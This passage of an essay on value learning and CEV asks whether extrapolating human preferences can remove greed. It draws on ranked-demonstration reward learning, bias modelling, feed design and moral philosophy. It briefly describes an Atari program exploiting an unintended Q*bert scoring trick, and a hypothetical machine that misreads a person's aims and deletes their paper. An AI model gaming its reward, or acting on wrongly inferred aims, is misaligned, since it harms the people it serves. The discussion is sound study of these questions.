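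Researchers have also tried pooling the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that in 2023 Wang and colleagues had a model answer each school maths problem several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points, apparently because the faulty lines of reasoning went wrong in different places.

Pooling different models has proved less reliable, because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models on legal questions was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer,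 but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

When people divide coins with a stranger, pooling their choices should help if some overestimate the chance that their gift will arrive and others underestimate it, because their errors would partly cancel. If they have all heard the same false rumour that couriers steal, the pooled choice will reflect the rumour. If most of them favour themselves, whether or not that is an error, pooling will preserve the habit and make it more consistent.

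### Saying which attempts were better

A shared error is easier to escape if someone can say which of two attempts went better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used such comparisons to train a program on poor play in eight Atari video games. They recorded the poor play from another program at twelve stages of its training and ranked the twelve attempts by score. They hid the score display, so the learning program had the ranking but not the scores behind it.

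Their method has two steps. First, a neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play, and adding up these rewards gives each attempt a total. If two attempts have totals A and B, the network's predicted probability that the second is better is

exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the ranking. Twelve attempts are enough to train the network because it compares thousands of short clips from them. In the second step, a new program practises the game, trying to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

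The ranking rules out explanations that the actions alone would allow. A reward of zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's rote planner, but it can't explain why one attempt ranks above another. The method can also surpass the best attempt in the record. If each attempt was better than the last because it kept the ball in play longer, the learned reward may keep rising for play that lasts longer than any of them.

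| Game | Average attempt | Best attempt | Program trained from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

The new program beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best average from three training runs. Still, a program that imitated the attempts directly scored below the attempts' average in every game.

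The new program scored zero on Hero, and its high scores on other games don't prove that it had learned what those games were about. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the real score poorly, but the program found by chance a trick that no attempt had shown, repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points.

Brown and colleagues then tested the method with an imperfect ranking. They described the goal of the game to paid online workers, showed them pairs of attempts, and asked which attempt was better. The workers' majority judgments matched the real scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but the program still beat the best attempt in five games out of eight. When given attempts by human novices, ranked by true score, the program beat the best novice in three games out of five.

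In another test, on simulated robots learning to move, Brown and colleagues assumed that later attempts were better than earlier ones instead of having anyone rank them. In most cases the results were about as good as with the true ranking. The robots improved because their training rewarded them for moving forward. But a society can change for other reasons, so if we ranked each century's conduct above the last, the learned reward would favour whatever had changed, including changes for the worse.

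*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* offers guarantees for inferring the aims of someone who is improving, but only under particular assumptions about how they learn. Ranking is now a routine part of training chatbots, and the result depends on what the people making the comparisons prefer.

### Describing the error

Someone who knows how people go wrong may be able to correct for it without a ranking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and who give in to temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth.

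With k set to 1, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for about $3.23. So a month ahead, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the larger sum, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

Evans and colleagues imagined a diner who walks through a small town to find lunch. A naive diner sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their model covers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and random noise, and gives more weight to those that make the diner's walks more likely.

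In the most telling example from Evans and colleagues, the diner eats doughnuts twice and reaches the cafe once, but takes the long way round to get there, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes doughnuts better. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner really preferred the cafe, although counting choices would suggest a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% agreed with the model.

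The split was 27 people to 23, so the example shows that such an inference is possible, but not that it is reliable. In a separate experiment, people who saw a single walk and knew nothing about the diner's beliefs explained it by false beliefs or ordinary tastes more often than by temptation. For instance, the diner might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

If the observer knows what kind of error to expect, mistakes can reveal more about what a person wants than rational choices would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so their choice doesn't show which reward they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better.

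But the observer has to know that this person is an optimist, and assuming the wrong error can make things worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blames short-sighted discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

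Shah and colleagues therefore tried to have a program learn the errors from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational. They tested both alternatives on simulated agents moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and others also acted with random noise.

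Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward the method had inferred. Assuming that the agents were perfectly rational gave an average of 67%, and assuming rationality with random noise gave 80%. Learning the agents' errors from tasks with known rewards gave about 90%, and learning them from a near-rational starting point gave about 86%. When the program had to learn errors and rewards together with no assumption about how rational the agents were, it learned almost nothing about what they wanted, and the score fell to 3% or less.

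To learn the errors, the program had to represent planning with a neural network, which planned less accurately than an exact method. When the agents acted without random noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases scored higher than the program that had learned from known rewards, both for a fully rational agent (98% against 87%) and for all five biased ones. With some kinds of noisy agent, however, the exact planner's score fell to about 9%. Shah and colleagues thought that better planning networks would make the approach more practical, and they had not yet tried it on real people.

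### Impulse and judgement behind the same clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a model of error to social media. It compares a website to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl because the guest evidently likes crisps, or take it away because the guest would be glad of help to stop eating. Even a host who cares only about the guest's happiness can't tell from the empty bowl which to do.

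In their model, a user has a considered self and an impulsive self. Each item in a feed is worth v on average to the considered self while its interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the considered self would like. On average, then, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and goes on to view another p/(1 − p) out of impulse. The value of the whole session to the considered self is

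(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Take two feeds in which v is 3 and W is 1.

| | q | p | Items wanted | Items viewed on impulse | Total items | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second feed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Swapping p and q doesn't change how long people stay, so any given session length is as likely on one feed as on the other. Even after observing a million sessions on each feed, the website's operators could not tell the feeds apart by session length, although the first is worth more than twice as much to users.

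Suppose the owner of the second feed makes it more and more tempting and measures success by the length of sessions. Sessions grow until p reaches 0.8 and the average user views six items, four of them on impulse. At that point the session is worth nothing to the considered self, and if the feed becomes any more tempting, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever temptation is all that changes, the feed that keeps people longest is worth nothing to them. But if more tempting items are also better, some increase in temptation can be good for the user.

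They suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing this with how long they actually stayed. The answer would be three items out of four in the first feed and two out of four in the second. Surveys provide far less data than clicks, but a small one might be enough to show what kind of feed a website has.

The website can learn from the survey what the considered self wanted, but not whether that self is the one to satisfy. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt the considered self's point of view and treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Most people who have stayed up too late watching videos would agree with that choice, but the model would work equally well with the roles reversed, for a person who plans every hour and is happy only when an impulse interrupts the plan.

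### Taking away the score

In each of these studies, the researchers had a standard of success that did not depend on what they had inferred from the record. Zhang and colleagues knew their programs had improved because they could test them against Stockfish. Brown and colleagues could check the game scores, and Shah and colleagues had written the agents' rewards themselves.

Pooling chess moves works partly because nearly all the players are trying to win. If most of them had been parents letting their children win, a program imitating their moves at low temperature would have become very good at losing, and someone would have had to specify that the aim was to win. Condorcet's theorem likewise assumes that the question has a right answer before anyone votes. The question of whether to keep 90 coins or 50 may not have a right answer in this sense, and the people dividing the coins don't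 share an aim as chess players do.

A ranking also needs someone who knows what counts as better. Brown and colleagues told their workers the goal of each game, but people asked to rank human conduct would have to bring their own goals. A greedy judge might rank the most profitable swindle highest. To correct for known errors, an observer needs a list of them and must decide which of a person's conflicting wishes to respect. Surveys and regrets can help with both, but they are not part of the record in the narrow sense.

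We can roughly score many stupid actions against the person's own aim. Fred can open the box and see whether the diamond is there, the sender can find out whether the coins arrived, and the student knows whether the paper was on time. When the aim is this clear, a procedure that learns from flawed choices can test its corrections against results, so there is good reason to expect it to do better than the people it learned from.

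Ethics rarely has a test like a game's score. Brown and colleagues could tell only from the score that their method had worked on Breakout and failed on Hero. The trick in Q\*bert was also a success by score, though a player who cared about the spirit of the game might call it cheating. If a program derived a new way of dividing wealth from a ranked record of human conduct, people would have no score to check, and they might disagree about whether the result was a success like Breakout, a failure like Hero or a trick like the one in Q\*bert.

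## Do more knowledge and thought remove greed?

When nobody can score the result of an extrapolation, one alternative is to rely on people's own judgment under better conditions. According to full-information accounts in moral philosophy, a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. CEV is similarly based on what we would want if we "knew more" and "thought faster".

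Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases in which actual desires are a poor guide. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would fail. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Philosophers from Henry Sidgwick to John Rawls have therefore looked to informed desires instead. David Enoch doubts that they can justify this change, but Sobel thinks they can, because an informed person has an accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares the procedure to a careful ice-cream test, in which tasters cleanse their palates between flavours and try them in different orders.

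Such a test would show which flavour a taster likes best, but it wouldn't make the taster care whether anyone else got any ice cream. Philosophers who defend full-information accounts don't usually claim that more information would make people care about others. John Stuart Mill, who inspired many of these accounts, asked which of two options people acquainted with both would prefer, apart from moral considerations. If a greedy desire survives full information, then on these accounts satisfying it would be good for the greedy person, but they don't settle whether anyone should help.

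Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why these theories tie a person's good so closely to their own motivations. If someone's good had no connection with anything that could move them, they might reasonably ask why they should care about it. But a theory that starts from what could move a person must also start from their greed.

### Three tests for a thief

In one version of the diamond story, Fred has no false beliefs about the boxes, knows that the diamond belongs to his neighbour, and asks for it anyway.

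Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), would put Fred's desire through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Fred would repeatedly picture the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire would be rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded. Brandt called this value-free reflection because nobody tells Fred what he ought to want. Rosati (1995) notes that Brandt required only available information, though she thinks fairly obvious objections lead naturally to requiring full information.

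If Fred repeatedly pictures his neighbour coming home to an empty drawer, he might stop wanting the diamond, or he might get used to the picture. The facts also include how much he would enjoy owning the diamond, and repeatedly picturing that could strengthen his desire. The test does not rule out any desire in advance, so the result depends on Fred's psychology.

Brandt claimed that someone who had been through this process would choose a society with a utilitarian moral code, one designed to produce the most welfare overall. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, argues that this choice depends mostly on the person's existing benevolence. If so, learning about his neighbour's grief would change Fred's mind only if he already cared somewhat about the neighbour.

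Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. This informed self acts as an adviser, who has vivid and complete knowledge of the person and their circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning about facts or means. Railton uses an adviser because a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. A LessWrong article co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. They would benefit from looking up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up.

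Fred's adviser would know whether the neighbour keeps a dog, whether Fred will panic when the police call, and whether the diamond will make him happy. The adviser may well want Fred to lose interest in the diamond. But his reasons would come from Fred's concerns, and if those are selfish, he would object to theft only when it was bad for Fred. If nobody would ever find out and Fred would enjoy the diamond for years, the adviser could want him to steal it.

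In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something of the right kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure whether something is good for them often try to get to know it better by imagining it. For Fred, that could mean imagining both a life with the diamond and his neighbour's life without it.

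Fred's greed may fail this test simply because other people don't share it. If "we" means everyone, one man's taste for his neighbour's property can't make theft a value, but one person's kindness can't make helping others a value either. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a recurring problem for theories of this type, which is what they should say when something doesn't produce the same response in all of us. Lewis also worried about how much his theory made value depend on our psychology. He denied that it quite implied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admitted that it came "too close for comfort".

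LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition as a moral theory addresses part of this worry by tying the meaning of "right" to the mind a person has now. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right. You would just want to do something that wasn't right. This protects the standard from later tampering, but it doesn't help if the mind was already greedy.

### What a new fact can change

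Simple arithmetic shows when information would help. Suppose a trader gains 10 by using a false weight. His customers lose h, measured in the same units of welfare, and he gives their loss a weight of w against his own gain. He cheats whenever

10 > w × h.

He believes that the customers lose 20, but they are poor and actually lose 60 from the missing grain. The table shows how learning this would affect four traders who differ only in w.

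| Weight on customers' loss | Felt cost if the loss is 20 | Felt cost if the loss is 60 | Effect of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 12 | stops cheating |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | keeps cheating |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | keeps cheating |
| −0.1 | −2 | −6 | cheats more eagerly |

The first trader's greed rested partly on ignorance, and learning a single fact removes it. The second cares about his customers, but too little for this fact to matter. The third doesn't care about them at all. The last enjoys their misfortune, so the fact makes cheating more attractive to him.

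Information can also make people act more greedily, if they have been behaving well because they overestimate the harm of behaving badly. Suppose a trader gives other people's losses a weight of 0.2, and has stayed honest because he believes that each false measure costs a family 60. If he learns that the real figure is 30, the family's loss counts for 6 in his decision instead of 12, and he starts to cheat.

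In this model, facts change h but not w. Brandt's vivid repetition might change w too. A trader who watched hungry children for a month might care more about them. We could describe this as learning what hunger is like or as training him to be kinder. Learning belongs under "knew more", but if it is training, someone had to choose what to train him towards, since a month of watching rich traders enjoy their money might have made him care less.

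Thinking faster also has mixed effects. A trader who thinks longer may notice that he resents being cheated by his own suppliers, or that he wants his children to be proud of him. He may also notice a way to cheat that no inspector would catch. More thought can show him that two of his aims conflict, but he needs some further preference or principle to decide between them.

### Caligula and the man who ignored Tuesdays

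Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, think reasoning serves desires it did not create. On their view, a person could know everything relevant, make no mistakes, and still be selfish or cruel. Their best-known example is the Roman emperor Caligula as imagined in *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard, 1999), a reply to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer and does so with perfect consistency. He understands exactly how his victims feel and enjoys it, so telling him more about their pain would only add to his pleasure.

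Sharon Street calls people of this sort "ideally coherent eccentrics". She defends the possibility of another, invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way except when they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street argues that the man looks irrational mostly because we have trouble imagining him fully.

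How coherent the man is depends on the details of his story. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he wakes on Tuesday regretting the operation. Street herself points out that his earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self, because they plan to make it suffer so that they don't have to.

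That version resembles greed, because the Monday self takes a benefit and leaves someone else worse off. If the Monday self makes no error of reasoning, it is hard to see what error Fred makes when he does the same to his neighbour. Monday and Tuesday belong to one life, so one could say the man is working against himself. That gives no reason to call Fred irrational, because he and his neighbour have separate lives.

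LessWrong supports the Humean side with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Moral arguments don't change what it does, and it makes no cognitive error by ignoring them. If a valid argument had to be able to persuade every possible mind, this machine alone would make every moral argument invalid. LessWrong concludes that an argument can be good without persuading every mind.

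Thought experiments can show that coherent greed is possible, but not how common it is. Real people have mixed motives and grow up among others, and most care about somebody. A procedure that starts from real people could remove much of their greed by giving them more information, even if the Humeans are right that a coherent Caligula is possible. It would still need a way to deal with the greed that remained.

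### Can reason rule out an aim?

The opposing view is that full rationality limits what a person can aim at, as well as how they pursue it. Michael Smith defends a view of this kind in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), starting from how people deliberate. He asks how anyone could ever act on a decision if they could conclude that an option was desirable and then coherently add that they didn't care. Tiredness, illness or despair can stop people from wanting what they judge desirable, but a perfectly rational person would not fail in this way. So, he says, someone who judges an action desirable and has no motive to do it is irrational.

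If this holds for moral judgements too, rational thought would help with one kind of greed. If Fred sincerely believes that stealing the diamond is wrong but has no motivation at all to leave it alone, his reasoning is faulty, and better thinking would correct it. This doesn't yet show whether better thinking would change Fred if he never thought stealing it was wrong, or if he has some motivation to leave it alone but wants the diamond more.

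Smith takes the main challenge from Philippa Foot. If we tell a man he should catch the noon train because he wants to go home, we withdraw the advice when he changes his mind. We don't withdraw the claim that he shouldn't be cruel when he tells us that kindness serves none of his interests. This makes morality look like a demand of reason, but rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. Someone who receives a letter written in the third person should answer it in the third person, yet nobody thinks they are irrational if they answer in the first. Foot therefore asks what makes morality different.

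Smith replies that our reasons for holding a moral belief are also reasons to be motivated by it. A person can know the rules of etiquette without embracing them, but on his view someone who accepts the case against cruelty has already accepted a reason not to be cruel. This is a very good description of people who deliberate morally. A Humean can grant that and still say that Caligula knows what others count as the case against cruelty without accepting it, just as a rude guest can know the rules of etiquette.

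In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard asks what gives moral concepts the right to make laws for us, especially when morality demands something hard. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, she argues that even a tyrant must act for reasons, because human beings can step back from their impulses. In her view, they can have reasons only if they have some conception of who they are. Their humanity is the source of those reasons, so anyone who acts at all must value their own humanity. She concludes that human beings are valuable.

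This argument is powerful because Caligula can't escape it by having unusual tastes. He acts, so he treats some things as worth doing, and on Korsgaard's view he thereby values the capacity that makes them worth doing. But a Humean can object that Caligula may value the humanity that is the source of his own reasons and remain indifferent to the humanity that is the source of yours. A Kantian can answer that whatever gives his humanity its standing is something every human being has, and that he can't name a relevant difference. Caligula might reply that the difference is that it is his. I think the two sides remain stuck on whether that is a reason or only a refusal to give one.

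A newer defence is based on what it takes to understand pain rather than on the nature of agency. On this argument, an all-understanding sadist is impossible. To fully understand that someone is suffering, a person has to represent what the suffering is like by having something of the experience. But taking delight in an experience makes it less unpleasant. If Caligula delighted in the agony he was representing, his representation would be milder than what his victim felt, so he would not fully understand it.

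The argument depends on a demanding notion of understanding, and a critic could say that Caligula already knows from memory what agony is like. Even if the argument succeeds, it helps more with cruelty than with greed. It shows that someone who fully understood another person's suffering, and took any attitude to it, would be against it. The trader with a weight of 0.1 is already against his customers' suffering, but he minds it less than he likes the money.

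Korsgaard's argument would do more against greed if it worked, since it suggests that other people's humanity has the same standing as one's own. A designer who used only "knew more" and "thought faster" wouldn't have to decide whether she was right. If reason rules out greed, people who reasoned well enough would discover this, and the extrapolation would include their discovery. Otherwise, they would still be greedy after the extrapolation, and would probably pursue their greed more methodically.

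### Who is left to judge?

The argument so far assumes that a person could become fully informed and still be the same judge. David Sobel made some of the best-known objections to idealisation in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, though he later defended it against Enoch. The article co-written by crazy88 applies four of these objections to CEV.

A person's outlook changes over time, so Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty would have different informed selves, who might give conflicting advice. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing one against the other.

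Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to approach another with an open mind. Someone who has spent forty years as a monk can't then find out what it is like to be a trader who has never doubted the value of money. The best remedy Sobel can find is amnesia. The person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is not much like living it, so the person might judge it badly, and the process might also drive them mad.

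A person who had become nearly perfect might see their ordinary self the way we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead.

A deeper problem than limited memory is that full information removes limitations that, Sobel says, "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do (quoted in Murphy 1999). Fred wants the diamond partly because he will die, can own only a few beautiful things, and has never been rich. A being without those limits may not want it, but that could be because it is no longer much like Fred.

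Connie Rosati objects that such a being would lack authority over the actual person. As Norlin (1995) summarises her view, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that information will cure greed. If the informed Fred has changed only a little, he probably still wants the diamond. If he has lived his neighbour's life and a thousand others, he may not want it, but the actual Fred can ask why he should listen to such a stranger. After so many changes, nobody can be sure that all of them were improvements, and the stranger may have picked up vices Fred never had.

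CEV has some protection here because it is meant to help a machine find out what people value, not to define what is good for Fred, and it can tolerate some error. The LessWrong article suggests simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This gives a rule for combining their views without requiring anyone to live a thousand lives and remember them all. The article acknowledges that no member could compare every life, that a careless choice of members could lead to "a vote by the mad", and that the simulated people might themselves have moral claims. It is also less sure that the parliament answers the worry about being better off dead. Whether the parliament removes greed depends largely on its members, because if every version of Fred still wants his neighbour's diamond, they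 will all vote to get it.

### Ordinary thinking as evidence

Psychologists can run experiments on ordinary reflection, though not on ideal reflection. For example, they could ask people to divide 100 coins with a stranger, making half the people decide quickly and the other half wait before deciding. If those who waited kept more coins, that would suggest that thought makes people greedier, at least in the short term.

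The comparison would cover perhaps half a minute of thought about a small sum. That might be long enough to work out what one can get away with, but hardly long enough to reconsider what one owes to strangers. Some people in the hurried group might also misunderstand the rules and give away more than they meant to. A difference between the groups would then come from correcting that mistake, not from a change in how much people cared.

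Professors who teach ethics provide a longer test, because they think about right and wrong for a living. If they treated other people no better than professors in other departments did, we could reasonably doubt that years of moral thought improve conduct. But a professor may conclude that she ought to give more to charity and then fail to do it. Her bank statements would show the failure, while an extrapolation of her volition would give more weight to her conclusion. Those who choose to become ethicists may also have differed from their colleagues from the start.

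Randomly assigning students to a class on a subject such as the ethics of eating meat would remove that last difficulty. If those students then bought less meat than the other students, the class would have changed their behavior. It would be harder to tell whether they had responded to the arguments, to new facts about farms, or to a teacher whose opinion they could guess.

Such evidence most directly tests the modest claim that people often care enough about others for facts and arguments to affect what they do. If a few hours of discussion can change people's behavior, a procedure with far more time and better information might change it more. Even if short reflection has no effect, long reflection might, since most people take years to change their minds about anything important. Neither result would show what someone with consistent, selfish aims would want after learning everything.

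### The part that new facts leave alone

In a comment on the article co-written by crazy88, Yudkowsky applies the same kind of correction as in the lemonade example to someone about to drink bleach that they think is water. The machine's model of the person keeps what they ultimately want but replaces their beliefs with the machine's better ones, so the modelled person asks for water.

If the machine gives Fred better beliefs and more time to think about taking his neighbour's diamond, it doesn't directly change his greedy preference for his own gain. Better beliefs may change his mind if he cares about his neighbour and has underestimated the loss, and more thought may help if the theft would damage his other aims. These are real improvements, and they may cover a large share of what people call greed. But if Fred has foreseen the consequences correctly and still prefers his own gain, running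 the model again produces the same request.

A programmer also can't solve this by telling the machine to make Fred less greedy. In the same comment, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a chess programmer to have the program make "good moves". The advice is correct, but the program needs a condition it can check, such as whether a position is a win. "Less greedy" has the same problem until someone specifies how much weight Fred should give to the neighbour's loss, and if the programmer chose that weight, Fred would be held to the programmer's standard.

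CEV therefore adds the clause that we be "more the people we wished we were", which lets the machine look among Fred's wishes about himself for a standard by which to judge his desires. When Fred hated Steve, he also hoped to stop hating people, and Yudkowsky could treat that hope as a reason to discount the hatred. For his greed to be discounted in the same way, the Fred who wants his neighbour's diamond would have to wish he were less greedy.

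## Where could a standard less greedy than the conduct come from?

Fred asked for his neighbour's diamond and took it, and nothing in those actions suggests that he wishes he were less greedy. Evidence of a better standard would have to come from the rest of Fred's mind or from other people. Yudkowsky thinks most people already hold such a standard, and he sees evidence for it even in their contempt for one another.

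### The critic's own standard

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky answers a critic who says other people are "no-good rotten bastards" and asks why their extrapolated volitions would be any better. He asks what the critic is comparing these people with. Anyone who calls people rotten has some idea of how they could be nicer, and a human brain produced that idea. So human brains can produce a standard that human conduct fails to meet. A procedure that examines minds as well as actions could find this standard and extrapolate from it.

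Yudkowsky says much the same to people who imagine a horrible result of extrapolation and recoil from it. He wants the extrapolation to run through the part of the mind that recoils, not the part that imagined the result. To extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, a programmer would first have to judge that compassion was better. Yudkowsky would rather give the machine access to people's ability to make such judgements than a list of judgements already made.

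Some critics would say that their standard came from scripture and not from a human brain. This makes little difference to the argument, because a model of a believer's mind would include the belief.

More seriously, the complaint may not express a standard at all. A customer who calls a trader rotten may only mind losing his grain. If he would happily have used the same false weight himself, his complaint shows that he dislikes being cheated, as greedy people do too. A person can also see that things are bad without any idea of what would be better. Yudkowsky concedes that the complaint doesn't logically imply a better alternative, and that we could "just be screwed".

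Even if the critic has a better standard, the people being criticised may not share it. Yudkowsky doubts that most people lack the wish to be better, and says the wish looks culturally universal. But he calls his evidence worthless because it is only intuition, and adds that history books seldom record what the less admirable half of humanity thought. If only a minority want to be better, the outcome depends on whose minds the procedure covers.

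The standard may also be too weak, because a person can sincerely wish to care more about others and still not wish to care enough to change what he does. Suppose the trader gains 10 by cheating and gives his customers' loss of 60 a weight of 0.1, and the procedure replaces that weight with the one he wishes he gave. If he wishes it were 0.15, the loss counts for 9 and he still cheats. He stops only if the new weight is more than 1/6.

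### A rule for everyone else

Many people condemn greed in others and excuse it in themselves. That is hypocritical, but a procedure that combines many people's wishes may still be able to use their condemnation of greed.

Suppose 100 traders buy from one another. A trader who uses false weights gains 10, and the other 99 lose 20 between them. If everyone cheats, each trader gains 10 and loses 20, so all 100 prefer universal honesty to universal cheating. Each trader would most like to be the only one allowed to cheat, but the other 99 would oppose that exemption. A procedure based on what the traders agree on could therefore arrive at a rule against false weights, even if every trader's record was full of cheating and none of them cared about the others.

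Yudkowsky expects something similar with love and hatred. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes conflict. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, which Yudkowsky compares to the photons in a laser.

The traders' rule protects only the people whose wishes count. If the traders also sell to villagers who have no say, all 100 can agree to cheat the villagers. If a majority can set the rule, 60 traders can agree to cheat the other 40. The rule is less greedy than the traders' conduct, but the traders are as greedy as before, and they would drop the rule wherever it no longer benefited them.

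### Wanting to want something else

To get further than this, a procedure needs people with a higher-order desire to be less greedy themselves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated such desires with an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. He contrasted this addict with another who is content to be addicted. Both may take the drug equally often, so we might not be able to tell them apart from a record of their actions, but only the first would be grateful to someone who cured him.

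The Fred who has decided to kill Steve resembles the unwilling addict, because he hopes to stop hating people. In Yudkowsky's telling, this hope is mixed up with a local myth, since Fred expects to grow into a celestial being of pure energy. If Fred had better beliefs, he would stop accepting the myth and might lose the hope too. Yudkowsky supposes that the hope instead grows stronger over the years after Fred stops believing in celestial beings. That is an assumption about this Fred, and another man who stopped believing the myth might conclude that there was no reason to stop hating.

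Yudkowsky calls what we are "human" and what we wish we were "humane", and he wants the procedure to follow the humane side. The procedure would therefore first determine which of his desires Fred wants included in his volition, and only then determine what that volition is.

A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, but his horror alone doesn't give him more authority than the Fred who planned it. Weakening almost any desire could produce a person who disowns what that desire led to. With less pity, Fred might be disgusted that he ever hesitated. If a father loved his children less, he might regret the money he spent on them, but nobody would take this as proof that he never really wanted to spend it.

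The test requires a reason to weaken hatred rather than pity, and Yudkowsky finds it in Fred's own hope. But that hope is also one of Fred's desires, and being about another desire doesn't obviously mean it should prevail. Fred might also have a desire about the hope, such as a wish to stop being so soft. Arbital acknowledges this problem when it lists greater self-control among the improvements an extrapolation should make, adding in a parenthesis that this raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which others.

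A better argument for siding with the hope is that Fred lies to himself about the hatred. He needs the false excuse of protecting other people because he doesn't accept hatred as a reason to kill. By his own standards, then, he would lose his justification for the plan if he saw his motives clearly. He doesn't need a similar excuse for the hope. This gives Fred's hope some authority over his hatred without assuming that higher-order desires always take priority.

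The argument doesn't help with people who are greedy without self-deception. Fred might say frankly that he wants the diamond because it is beautiful and he would rather have it than let his neighbour keep it. If he isn't relying on an excuse and doesn't wish to be different, nothing in him rejects the theft.

Higher-order desires can also be worse than the conduct they would correct. A businessman who is ashamed of his soft heart, for example, may wish he were greedier. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in, and thinks himself wicked for not doing so. If a procedure made Huck more the person he wished he were, and did nothing else, Huck might turn Jim in. More knowledge and thought might change Huck's ideal, but then the correction would come from them and not from his higher-order desire.

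In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus asks what makes some human hearts bad and worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about fanatical ideologies. Fanatics are a particular problem for this part of CEV because they may have an unusually strong ideal of who they want to be, make real sacrifices for it, and regard any remaining sympathy for their enemies as a weakness to overcome. They would do better than most people if judged only by how strongly and sincerely they wish to improve.

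### Signs of a better standard in what people do

Some higher-order desires show up in behaviour. Gamblers in many countries can put themselves on a list of people casinos must turn away. Signing up removes an option, which makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted, like the diner who took the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop.

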